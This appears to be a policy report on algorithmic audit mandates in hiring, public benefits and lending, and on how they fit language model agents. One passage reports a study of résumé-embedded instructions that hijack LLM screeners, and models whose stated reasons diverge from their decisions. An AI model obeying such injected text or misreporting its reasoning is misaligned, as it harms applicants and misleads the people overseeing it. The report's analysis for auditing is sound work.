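# What algorithmic audit mandates reveal about auditing language model agents in hiring, benefits and lending

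## What audit mandates require and how a language model agent decides

An audit mandate is a legal duty to have a decision system assessed or tested, either by an outsider or by the organisation that uses it. The mandates discussed here apply to software that helps make consequential decisions, meaning decisions about whether someone gets a job, a public benefit, credit or something similarly important. The oldest of these mandates predate language model agents, which hiring departments are now starting to use. A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, databases and messages, with little human direction between steps.

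A typical mandate involves four parties. The deployer is the employer, agency or lender that uses the system to make decisions about people. The vendor sells the system to the deployer. An auditor examines it, and a regulator checks that the examination took place and can punish a deployer who skipped it. Not every law assigns these roles to four separate parties. A Canadian government department largely assesses its own systems, and a bank examiner who reviews a lending model is both auditor and regulator.

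### The main regimes

Mandates take roughly three forms: an outside audit with a published result, an impact assessment that the system's user or maker completes itself, and ongoing supervision.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires the best-known outside audit. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), published by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains the duties. Every year an independent auditor must carry out a bias audit that calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race and compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate. The employer must publish a summary of the results, including the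 date of the audit, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses.

An auditor counts as independent if they do not work for the employer or the vendor, had no part in building, selling or using the tool, and have no direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the penalty for a missing audit, summary or notice at up to $1,500 per violation per day. Local Law 144 itself does not penalize a bad result or require the employer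 to act on it. An employer could publish a summary showing that its tool selects Black applicants half as often as white applicants and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

Governments have mostly chosen impact assessments for their own systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the responsible official to complete an assessment that places the system at one of four impact levels, and to publish the result. Higher levels bring heavier duties. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that qualified experts must also review systems at level II and above. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department that ignores it is accountable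 to the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

The United States has a comparable rule for federal agencies. In its 2025 memo M-25-21, the White House budget office (OMB) orders agencies to stop using "high-impact" AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* lists the other duties: testing before use, impact assessments before and throughout deployment, human oversight, and a remedy or appeal for the people affected. Waivers exist, but agencies must report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

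The EU AI Act also applies to private companies. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The provider, usually the vendor, must assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and in most hiring and lending cases it may do so without an outside assessor. Public agencies and lenders that deploy such a system must also assess its effects on fundamental rights.

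These high-risk duties do not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists their original start date as 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment often called the Digital Omnibus, moved it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. Systems on the market before the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

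In bank lending, US supervisors expect a bank to validate its own models. Examiners review that work during regular examinations, and their findings normally stay confidential. Separately, Regulation B requires a lender to send any applicant it turns down an adverse action notice stating the specific reasons.

| Regime | Who must comply | What they must do | Who checks | Does a bad result have consequences? |
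|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | Employers and employment agencies filling jobs in the city | Yearly bias audit, public summary, notice to candidates | Independent auditor; DCWP enforces | Not under this law |
| Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Canada | About 97 federal institutions | Published impact assessment before use | The department itself; expert reviewers from level II | A higher impact level brings heavier duties |
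| OMB memo M-25-21, United States | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Testing, impact assessment, oversight, appeals | The agency itself, with waivers reported to OMB | Yes: the agency must stop if it cannot mitigate the risk |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Providers and deployers of systems for hiring, credit and essential public services | Assessment before sale, oversight in use | Mostly the provider; national authorities afterwards | Yes: the provider must fix the system before sale, and fines are possible |
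| Bank supervision, United States | Banks that use models in lending | Validation of models; reasons for refusals | The bank's own validators, then examiners | Yes: supervisors can demand changes |
| SB 26-189, Colorado (from January 2027) | Companies that build or deploy tools for consequential decisions | Disclosure and record-keeping | State attorney general | No assessment, so no result to act on |

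The table includes Colorado because the state dropped a planned requirement for yearly impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the repeal of the original AI Act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports penalties of up to $20,000 per violation for failures of transparency and record-keeping. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes similar laws in Illinois, in force since January 2026, and Connecticut, where it says the rules for hiring tools start in October 2027. Both laws require employers to tell people about the AI, but neither requires an audit. Mandatory outside audits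 of hiring software therefore remain rare, so New York's experience with them matters more than the size of one city would suggest.

### From a scoring model to an agent

The vendor pymetrics is a clear example of the older kind of software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games. Software converted their play into measurements, and a model trained for the position used these to compute a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and the employer would then probably reject the applicant without a person looking at the application.

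This system, which uses computer games to choose staff, is convenient to audit because every applicant has one score and there is one cut-off. The same input also always gives the same output, so the researchers could rerun the models and work out what would have happened if each applicant had applied for every position.

Suppose a supermarket chain has 2,000 applications for 40 store manager jobs. This case is invented, but each part of it exists. The chain is the deployer. It buys a hiring agent from a vendor, which runs the agent on a language model rented from a third company, the model provider. The chain types in its job requirements, and the agent reads each application against them. If an application leaves something unclear, such as whether the candidate has managed staff, the agent asks the candidate by chat and may ask follow-up questions. It writes a half-page summary of each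 candidate and ranks all 2,000. It then sends the top 200 summaries to a recruiter and emails rejections to the other 1,800 candidates.

The ranking resembles the pymetrics score, and an auditor could treat it as one. But much of what determines a candidate's rank happens before the agent produces the ranking. Two candidates with similar careers may face different questions, because the agent chooses each question based on what it has just read. One may get a chance to fill a gap that the other is never asked about.

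Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, define a recruiting agent as a system that keeps track of a case, looks things up with tools, and chooses its next step based on what it finds. They grade automation in recruitment from A0, where software only extracts or rewrites text, to A4, where it can contact people or change records in other systems. The supermarket's agent belongs at A4. Because an agent uses tools and works in steps, it can make errors that a scoring model cannot: it can miss a source in a search, merge the records of two people with similar details, rely on an out-of-date web page, or send a message without approval. The final report may look sound after any of these errors, so Zhao and Wei argue that evaluators should examine the whole sequence of steps.

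A scoring model receives numbers, but a language model agent receives both its employer's instructions and the candidate's résumé as text, and has to keep them apart. Candidates can exploit this by writing instructions to the software into their résumés. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models as résumé screeners and found that clearly separating résumé text from instructions, together with explicit permission rules, could cut compliance with such embedded requests from about 96% to below 6%. It also found that the models' stated reasons often diverged from their decisions.

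The same experiment shows that results depend on details a buyer might think trivial. Roy and colleagues used 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgments in six forms, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a comparison of two candidates. Scores generally tracked real differences in qualifications better than pass/fail answers did. In the paired comparisons, the order of the two résumés changed which one the model chose. They conclude that readiness for use is a property of the configured system, not of the underlying model alone. An agent's configuration includes its model version, instructions, tools, data sources, memory and thresholds, and a change to any of these may change who gets the job.

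A language model agent can handle the same application differently on a second run, even if its configuration has not changed. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference, such as whether the agent asks a question, affects every later step. Group totals can conceal these differences. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026), which examines a procedure in which one agent evaluates for the employer and another argues for the candidate, draws on earlier research showing that two systems with similar overall results can treat individual people differently. An auditor who reruns the supermarket's agent might therefore find the same share of women in the top 200, even though some of the women are different.

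Responsibility for an audit is more complicated when the vendor rents its model from another company. In the pymetrics audit, one company held both the scores and the models behind them. Here, the supermarket holds the job requirements and hiring results, the vendor holds the instructions and probably the logs, and the model provider controls the model and may update or withdraw it. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for having an audit, although the employer knows the least about how the agent works.

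Agents similar to the hiring agent could be used in benefits and lending. A benefits agent would read a claim, ask the claimant for missing documents, check government databases and write a summary that recommends approval or denial to a caseworker. A lending agent would collect bank statements, question the applicant about irregular income, write a credit assessment and draft the reasons for a refusal. Both agents can strongly influence a decision even when a person signs it.

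### How far such agents are in use

Most employers now use AI somewhere in hiring, but few surveys count agents. The figure in O'Bannon's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026) covers AI in general, including far simpler tools. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, asked a narrower question in a poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. It found that 52% of employers already use structured AI interviews and that 73% either use them or plan to within a year, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Some of these AI interviewers may only read out a fixed list of questions, which would not make them agents, and Greenhouse has a commercial interest in reporting a high number. The demand is still plausible, because by Greenhouse's own count 97% of applications never lead to a conversation with anyone.

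The number of employers that let software reject people on its own is harder to determine. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers use AI agents to score and reject résumés before a person reads them, but gives no figure. Greenhouse recommends that a recruiter review the AI's scores before any applicant advances or is rejected.

The best evidence from live use concerns interviewing. In a field experiment that Zhao and Wei summarise, researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The AI interviews led to more offers, more job starts and better short-term retention. But human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, and the jobs were mainly entry-level service work at a single recruitment provider. Of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded, two involved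 a system at level A4, and none showed that software can safely make the final hiring decision.

Nobody seems to publish comparable figures for benefits agencies or lenders. Canada's guide to its directive lists systems that the directive covers, including software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial, software that summarises a client's file for the officer deciding eligibility, and chatbots that recommend a course of action to officers. Officials evidently expect departments to use such tools, but the list doesn't show how many already do.

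## Deciding whether a system must be audited

Under Local Law 144, employers decide for themselves whether a system must be audited, and they do not have to tell anyone what they decided or why. They seem to exclude most systems at this stage, and outsiders usually cannot tell which exclusions were lawful.

### New York's test

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes the three-part statutory definition. The tool must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence. It must issue a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

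The third part matters most, because DCWP gave "substantially assist or replace" a narrow meaning. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer meets the test only if it does one of three things:

1. It relies solely on the output and considers no other factor.
2. It uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

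Suppose two retailers license the same résumé scorer, and both base 40% of their hiring decision on its score. The first bases 30% on an interview and 30% on experience, so the score counts for more than any other factor and the retailer must have the scorer audited for bias. The second counts the interview for 40% and experience for 20%. It doesn't need an audit, because the interview counts as much as the score.

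The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, noted in its comments on the draft rule that a score that counts for 15% may need an audit if every other criterion counts for less, while one that counts for 40% may not. The group also described ways to design a hiring process to avoid audits. For example, an employer could buy several tools and weight them equally, so that none would need an audit.

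Many recruiters probably never assign percentages. Consumer Reports' *New Research* raises the case of an employer that says its factors are equally important while its hiring managers look mainly at the software's output. It is unclear how anyone outside the company would find out.

Weights are also a poor test when software acts before people do. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023), reports a lawyer's example of a tool that discards all but 30 résumés. An employer might argue that the tool is only one factor in a process that ends with interviews. But the people whose résumés were discarded never reached an interview, so in their case the employer arguably relied on the output alone. The rule's text supports the second view. It defines screening as deciding whether a candidate should advance, and DCWP gives the example of an employer that needs an audit for a résumé screener even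 though people make the final choice.

The law covers such screening only once a person has applied for a specific job. DCWP says no audit is needed for software that scans a résumé bank, contacts potential candidates or invites applications. The rule also excludes tools that only translate or transcribe text, such as a program that turns a recorded interview into a transcript.

### What 391 employers published

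For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed, which turned up two more audits.

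| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| No open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The count of notices is probably too low, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices sent by email. The sample consisted mainly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, but the researchers also included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, so the share with audits may be higher than among employers in general.

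Twenty-six employers answered the emails, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. Of the other three, two supplied an audit. One firm said it uses such tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for New York jobs. Employers' websites also showed some confusion about the test. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others said that they do not rely *solely* on automated tools, which does not exempt them if the tool still carries the most weight.

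A later search found more audits but a similarly low rate among large companies. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. The gap does not measure lawbreaking, because some applicant tracking software only stores and sorts files, and not every large American company hires in New York City.

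### Why a missing audit proves so little

Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice. Under DCWP's rule, whether the employer has broken the law depends on which explanation applies.

| Possible explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes, if its use meets the test |
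| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it back to reduce legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not over the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
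| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Employers that have not posted an audit may have an innocent reason. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some New York employers now avoid the tools altogether. But auditors have also described clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

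Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, a term that describes what the public can know rather than what an employer does. Each employer has either met its duty or not, but an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which, because the employer decides whether its system must be audited.

The search cannot establish the non-compliance rate, which is the share of employers covered by the law that break it, because it does not show how many employers the law covers. Of the 267 employers with open New York jobs, 14 had posted audits. The rate could be anywhere from zero, if the law covered only those 14, to 95%, if it covered all 267 and the other 253 had failed to post a required audit.

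The researchers could therefore report only how many employers visibly complied. Even that number may include cautious employers who published an audit the law didn't require. The 5% is a share of all the employers searched, not just those the law covered.

More searching would not solve this, because the missing information is inside the companies. Someone would have to ask each employer which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them. According to Wright and colleagues, the law gives DCWP no power to start such inquiries and relies on complaints instead. Rejected applicants cannot see how much weight an employer gave a tool, so they have little basis for a complaint.

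### The dispute over a narrow scope

Employers had argued for a narrow test while DCWP was writing the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) said that most employers treat a tool's output as one of many factors and let hiring managers ignore it. A company may run software on every application without anyone acting on the result. On this view, an audit would examine software that does not decide who gets the job.

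They also worried that a broad definition would include many ordinary programs. SHRM (2023), an association of human resources professionals, feared that the revised draft might cover software that only matches applicants to shifts they can work or places they can reach. It said employers would have to guess which of their systems needed an audit. Large employers also have a practical need for automation. In a comment posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, about 29 for each. It objected mainly to the ten-day notice period, which it said would delay urgent hiring.

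The Chamber got one of the changes it wanted. The first draft's third alternative covered employers that used an output to "overrule or modify" a conclusion. The Chamber asked DCWP to strike at least the words "or modify", and the second draft left them out. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023) objected that employers could now escape the law by describing an output as a recommendation, even if the people who received it simply approved it. An auditor told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside after the final rule appeared in April 2023 because they believed they had enough human involvement. By March 2024, Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, was telling readers of *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* (2024) that the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the "predominant role".

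The employers' argument would exempt the normal use of these products. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* points out that most commercial hiring tools sort and score applicants before people make the final decision. A rule that covers only software that replaces or dominates human judgment will miss much of the market, including tools that determine which applicants a manager ever considers.

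Wright and colleagues would base the duty to audit on the system's purpose instead. Their proposed definition covers any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both retailers in the earlier example would then need an audit. They concede that the present test may have the advantage of rewarding employers for relying less on software. But an employer can get that reward by describing its process differently, without changing it. A test based on purpose is also easier to check from outside, since a vendor's advertising usually shows what a product is for. SHRM's worry about scheduling software is reasonable, but a list of exclusions would address it.

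### How European law draws the line

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends first on its purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruiting and selecting people, deciding eligibility for essential public benefits, and assessing a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within one of these uses. A résumé screener is therefore still covered by Annex III if its vendor tells customers to have a recruiter confirm each result.

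Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out again. A provider may treat its system as not high-risk if the system is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
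- perform a task that prepares for an assessment.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that files documents into fixed folders or finds exact duplicates can qualify as procedural. Software that ranks documents or labels some of them "less useful" cannot, because ranking and labeling involve judgments that affect what happens next. A system that finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefit claim may be preparatory, but one that recommends how to decide the claim is not.

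The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which are always high-risk if their use is on the list. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work, their finances or their reliability. Most hiring and personal credit tools are designed to do this, so few of them should qualify for the exemption. Software that assesses only a company's accounts falls outside the listed credit use, which concerns natural persons.

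Under this scheme the provider classifies the system once for all its customers, so two employers that use the same product for its intended purpose start from the same classification, however each of them weights the results. The provider still decides whether its own system is exempt. But according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, anyone using the exemption must document the assessment and make an entry in a public database, so an outsider could at least see who had claimed it. A provider that says its product has no listed use would leave no such entry, so null compliance could still occur in that case.

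These are early readings of the law. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when the Commission adopts them.

European data protection law already has a different test, which comes from the case of a German applicant who was refused credit after SCHUFA, a credit information company, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always leads to refusal.

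The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people rights when such decisions are allowed, but it does not require an audit. Its test would still be useful in an audit law because it depends on what the lender does, not on how the lender describes its process. An auditor with access to the records could count how often the lender departs from the score. New York's second alternative instead requires a comparison with every other criterion, whose weights an employer may never have recorded.

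### The hiring agent under each test

The supermarket chain's hiring agent from the previous section needs an audit in New York. It ranks people, a ranking is a simplified output, and the chain rejects 1,800 of its 2,000 applicants based on the ranking alone. The agent also seems to fit the rule's technical definition of artificial intelligence, since the model determines which parts of an application matter and the agent classifies people on that basis. A lawyer might argue that a general language model falls outside the definition because it has learned to predict text rather than success as a store manager, but that argument seems weak.

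Small changes to the agent's job can change whether it must be audited. The table treats each task as the agent's only task, except where noted.

| What the agent does | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, on the draft guidelines | The SCHUFA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants and rejects most of them | Applies | High-risk | An automated decision, even without the ruling |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every file and gives the rank no more weight than experience | Does not apply | High-risk | Depends on how closely the recruiter follows the ranking |
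| Writes an assessment of each applicant, with no score or recommendation | Probably does not apply | High-risk | Unclear: the case concerned a numerical score |
| Chooses which applicants to question, and feeds the answers into a later assessment | Probably does not apply to the choice of questions | High-risk as part of the whole system | Unclear |
| Searches profiles and invites people to apply | Does not apply | High-risk if it evaluates the people it finds | Unclear |

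An employer can most easily avoid the New York law by having the agent write a prose summary of each candidate. DCWP defines a simplified output as a prediction or classification, and half a page about someone's career may be neither. An auditor could argue that a sentence such as "she has led large teams" is a classification, because the rule counts "assigning a skill or trait to a candidate" as one. That argument is reasonable, but DCWP's examples are scores, tags, recommendations and rankings, and an employer could easily decide that the law doesn't cover its summaries without telling anyone.

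This result is odd because a written summary can influence a recruiter more than a score does. A recruiter who receives a score of 62 may still open the application, but one who receives a fluent half-page summary may not, and then knows only what the agent reported about the applicant. If the summary leaves out a relevant job, the recruiter has no reason to look for it. The chain would also have to be careful about how the summaries are presented, because if the agent puts the most promising of the 2,000 first, it has produced a ranking again.

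The agent's questions are even harder to fit into New York's test. When the agent asks only one of two similar applicants for missing information, it has not scored either of them or decided who advances, but the applicant it asked may now have a stronger application. If the agent later ranks them, the bias audit's results will include the effect of this difference but won't show its cause. If a recruiter decides from the summaries instead, the law may not require an audit of any part of the process.

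Wright and colleagues' proposal would end the argument about weights, but it would not cover either of these cases because their definition still requires a score or ranking. The Center for Democracy & Technology's proposed test of whether the output is "an important or significant factor" has the same limit as long as the statute refers to simplified outputs. Both proposals were reasonable for the products of 2022 and 2023, when a hiring tool's final output was typically a number or a label.

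The European Commission's draft guidelines are better suited to agents. The Commission treats components that together influence a decision about a person as one system, and it names agentic systems as an example. A vendor could not separate the part that asks questions from the part that writes summaries and claim that each is only preparatory. A similar New York law would cover any system intended to evaluate or select applicants, whatever form its output takes, and would treat all the linked steps as one system. It could explicitly exclude transcription and interview scheduling, as long as they do not affect who advances.

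The same approach works for a benefits agent. The Commission accepts that software may be doing a narrow procedural task when it flags an incomplete form and returns it to the applicant. An agent that requests extra documents because it has classified a claim as suspicious is evaluating the claimant. The two programs send similar messages, so an auditor would need to know why the agent requested the documents to tell them apart.

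A test based on purpose works less well when the product has no fixed purpose. An employer can give a general office agent a folder of résumés and ask it whom to interview, without buying any hiring software. The European Commission addresses this in two ways. A system may count as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses. And a company that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on a provider's legal duties. In New York, the agent's list of names would be a recommendation, so the employer would need an audit if it gave the list the most weight. But no vendor would have an audit of that use to offer, and the manager who typed the request might not realise the company had started using a hiring tool.

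## Registering and assessing systems in public benefits

Government agencies also decide which of their systems a mandate covers, but many must then publish information about those systems. A register is a public list of the automated systems that agencies use, and an impact assessment covers the risks of a single system. Together they could prevent the null compliance that New York's hiring law produced, because anyone could see when a benefits system listed in a complete register had no assessment. But the existing registers, which agencies fill in themselves, have large gaps.

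### What the registers contain

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025) counts more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, from early research projects to tools in daily use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries and points out that the federal government has over 200 departments and agencies, so about four in five are absent from the register. Some of those may use no AI, but the register doesn't distinguish them from agencies that failed to report.

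The entries describe the software in more detail than the decisions it affects. They give each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, although 24% do not specify the data. Das and colleagues found little about how staff learn to interpret the outputs, and many entries mention no possible errors. The register describes 86% of the systems as internal tools for efficiency. That label can mislead in benefits, where a tool that only staff use may still affect claimants. One system for Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, identifies cases in which recalculating a payment would change nothing. If it identifies a case wrongly, the claimant may not get money they are owed.

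Canada publishes impact assessments separately from its register. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 by August 2024. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers only systems that are in use and that make or support decisions about people's rights or interests, so dividing 22 by the 409 registered systems would not give a compliance rate. By Das and colleagues' count, 44% of the registered systems were still in development. The directive also excludes some institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays the national child benefit.

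The United Kingdom's register grew quickly after a slow start. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which sets out what public bodies should publish about their algorithmic tools, became mandatory across central government in 2024. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months. The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a later total of 125. It also reports that the government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified by March of that year.

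That target measured how many of the departments' known tools had a record, so it did not account for tools they had missed. It also excluded the public bodies attached to departments. The ADM+S Centre's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* says that many high-risk systems identified by British civil society groups were still missing from the register.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations and checked whether the AI systems they reported were in the national Algorithm Register. The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which only 5% were in the register. Agencies may have had a fair reason not to list some of the others, since 167 of the 433 were experimental. But even if every registered system were among the remaining 266, only about 8%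 of those 266 would be registered.

The Dutch organisations also said they had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of their systems. The auditors concluded that agencies have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. This matters for benefits because the Employee Insurance Agency, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, was the second-largest user, with ten systems, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it would have missed any system that an organisation had overlooked or did not think of as AI.

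New York City has the same difficulty with its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations. The city still relies on agencies to report their own AI tools and has no complete inventory of them. Some of its risk assessments are voluntary. The city replied that its annual report in March 2026 documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but it doesn't show what share of their tools agencies reported. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to examine the tools and take complaints. It was due by June 2026, but the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

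### The American deadline

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards in OMB's memo M-25-21 to high-impact AI or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

Some agencies had done a good deal to comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact systems in use, and withdrew four others from use or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. Other inventories had visible gaps. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed two high-impact systems without information on how people could appeal. The Departments of Transportation,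 Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop. Health and Human Services runs the health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid.

Agencies could also meet the deadline by reclassifying a system as not high-impact, which removed the duty to test it. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails does not make decisions about people, but the inventories are too brief for an outsider to judge the reasons.

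M-25-21 presumes that some uses are high-impact. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, an agency can rebut this presumption if the output does not actually serve as "a principal basis for" the decision. The agency must then notify its own chief AI officer in writing. The principal-basis test resembles New York's test for hiring tools and has the same weakness. An agency could say that a benefits agent merely prepares a file for a caseworker, even if the caseworker rarely reads anything else.

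Waivers have mattered less so far. An agency can waive a safeguard that would unacceptably impede its critical operations, but FedScoop found that most inventories did not mention waivers. The one waiver it describes in use is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy does not class as high-impact. An agency that can reclassify a system has little reason to request a waiver, which it must report to OMB.

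| Government | Latest count | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 409 systems from 42 institutions (November 2025) | Over 200 departments and agencies exist; a quarter of entries do not specify data |
| United Kingdom | 125 records | The 2025 target excluded departments' associated public bodies |
| Netherlands | 433 systems reported to auditors (2024) | 5% were in the public register |
| United States | 28 federal agencies contacted about the April 2026 deadline | Five departments gave no public update or reply; others reclassified systems |
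| New York City | Record number of tools reported in March 2026 | No complete inventory; agencies report their own tools |

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment sets a system's impact level by assigning points to each answer in a questionnaire. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce that risk. In the sample question in *aia-eia-js*, a public copy of the questionnaire's source code, a "yes" adds three points and a "no" adds none.

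The calculation has three steps:

1. Add the points from the risk questions. This is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add the points from the mitigation questions, with a maximum of 77. If the total is at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, subtract 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise subtract nothing.
3. Divide the result by 169 and read off the impact level.

The credit is all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets the same credit as one with none.

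The next table converts the official percentage ranges into approximate points. The duties come from the directive's 2023 text, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Points out of 169 | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | 0–43 | None | The system | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | 44–85 | At least one expert | The system | No special approval |
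| III, high | 51–75% | 86–127 | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | 128–169 | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

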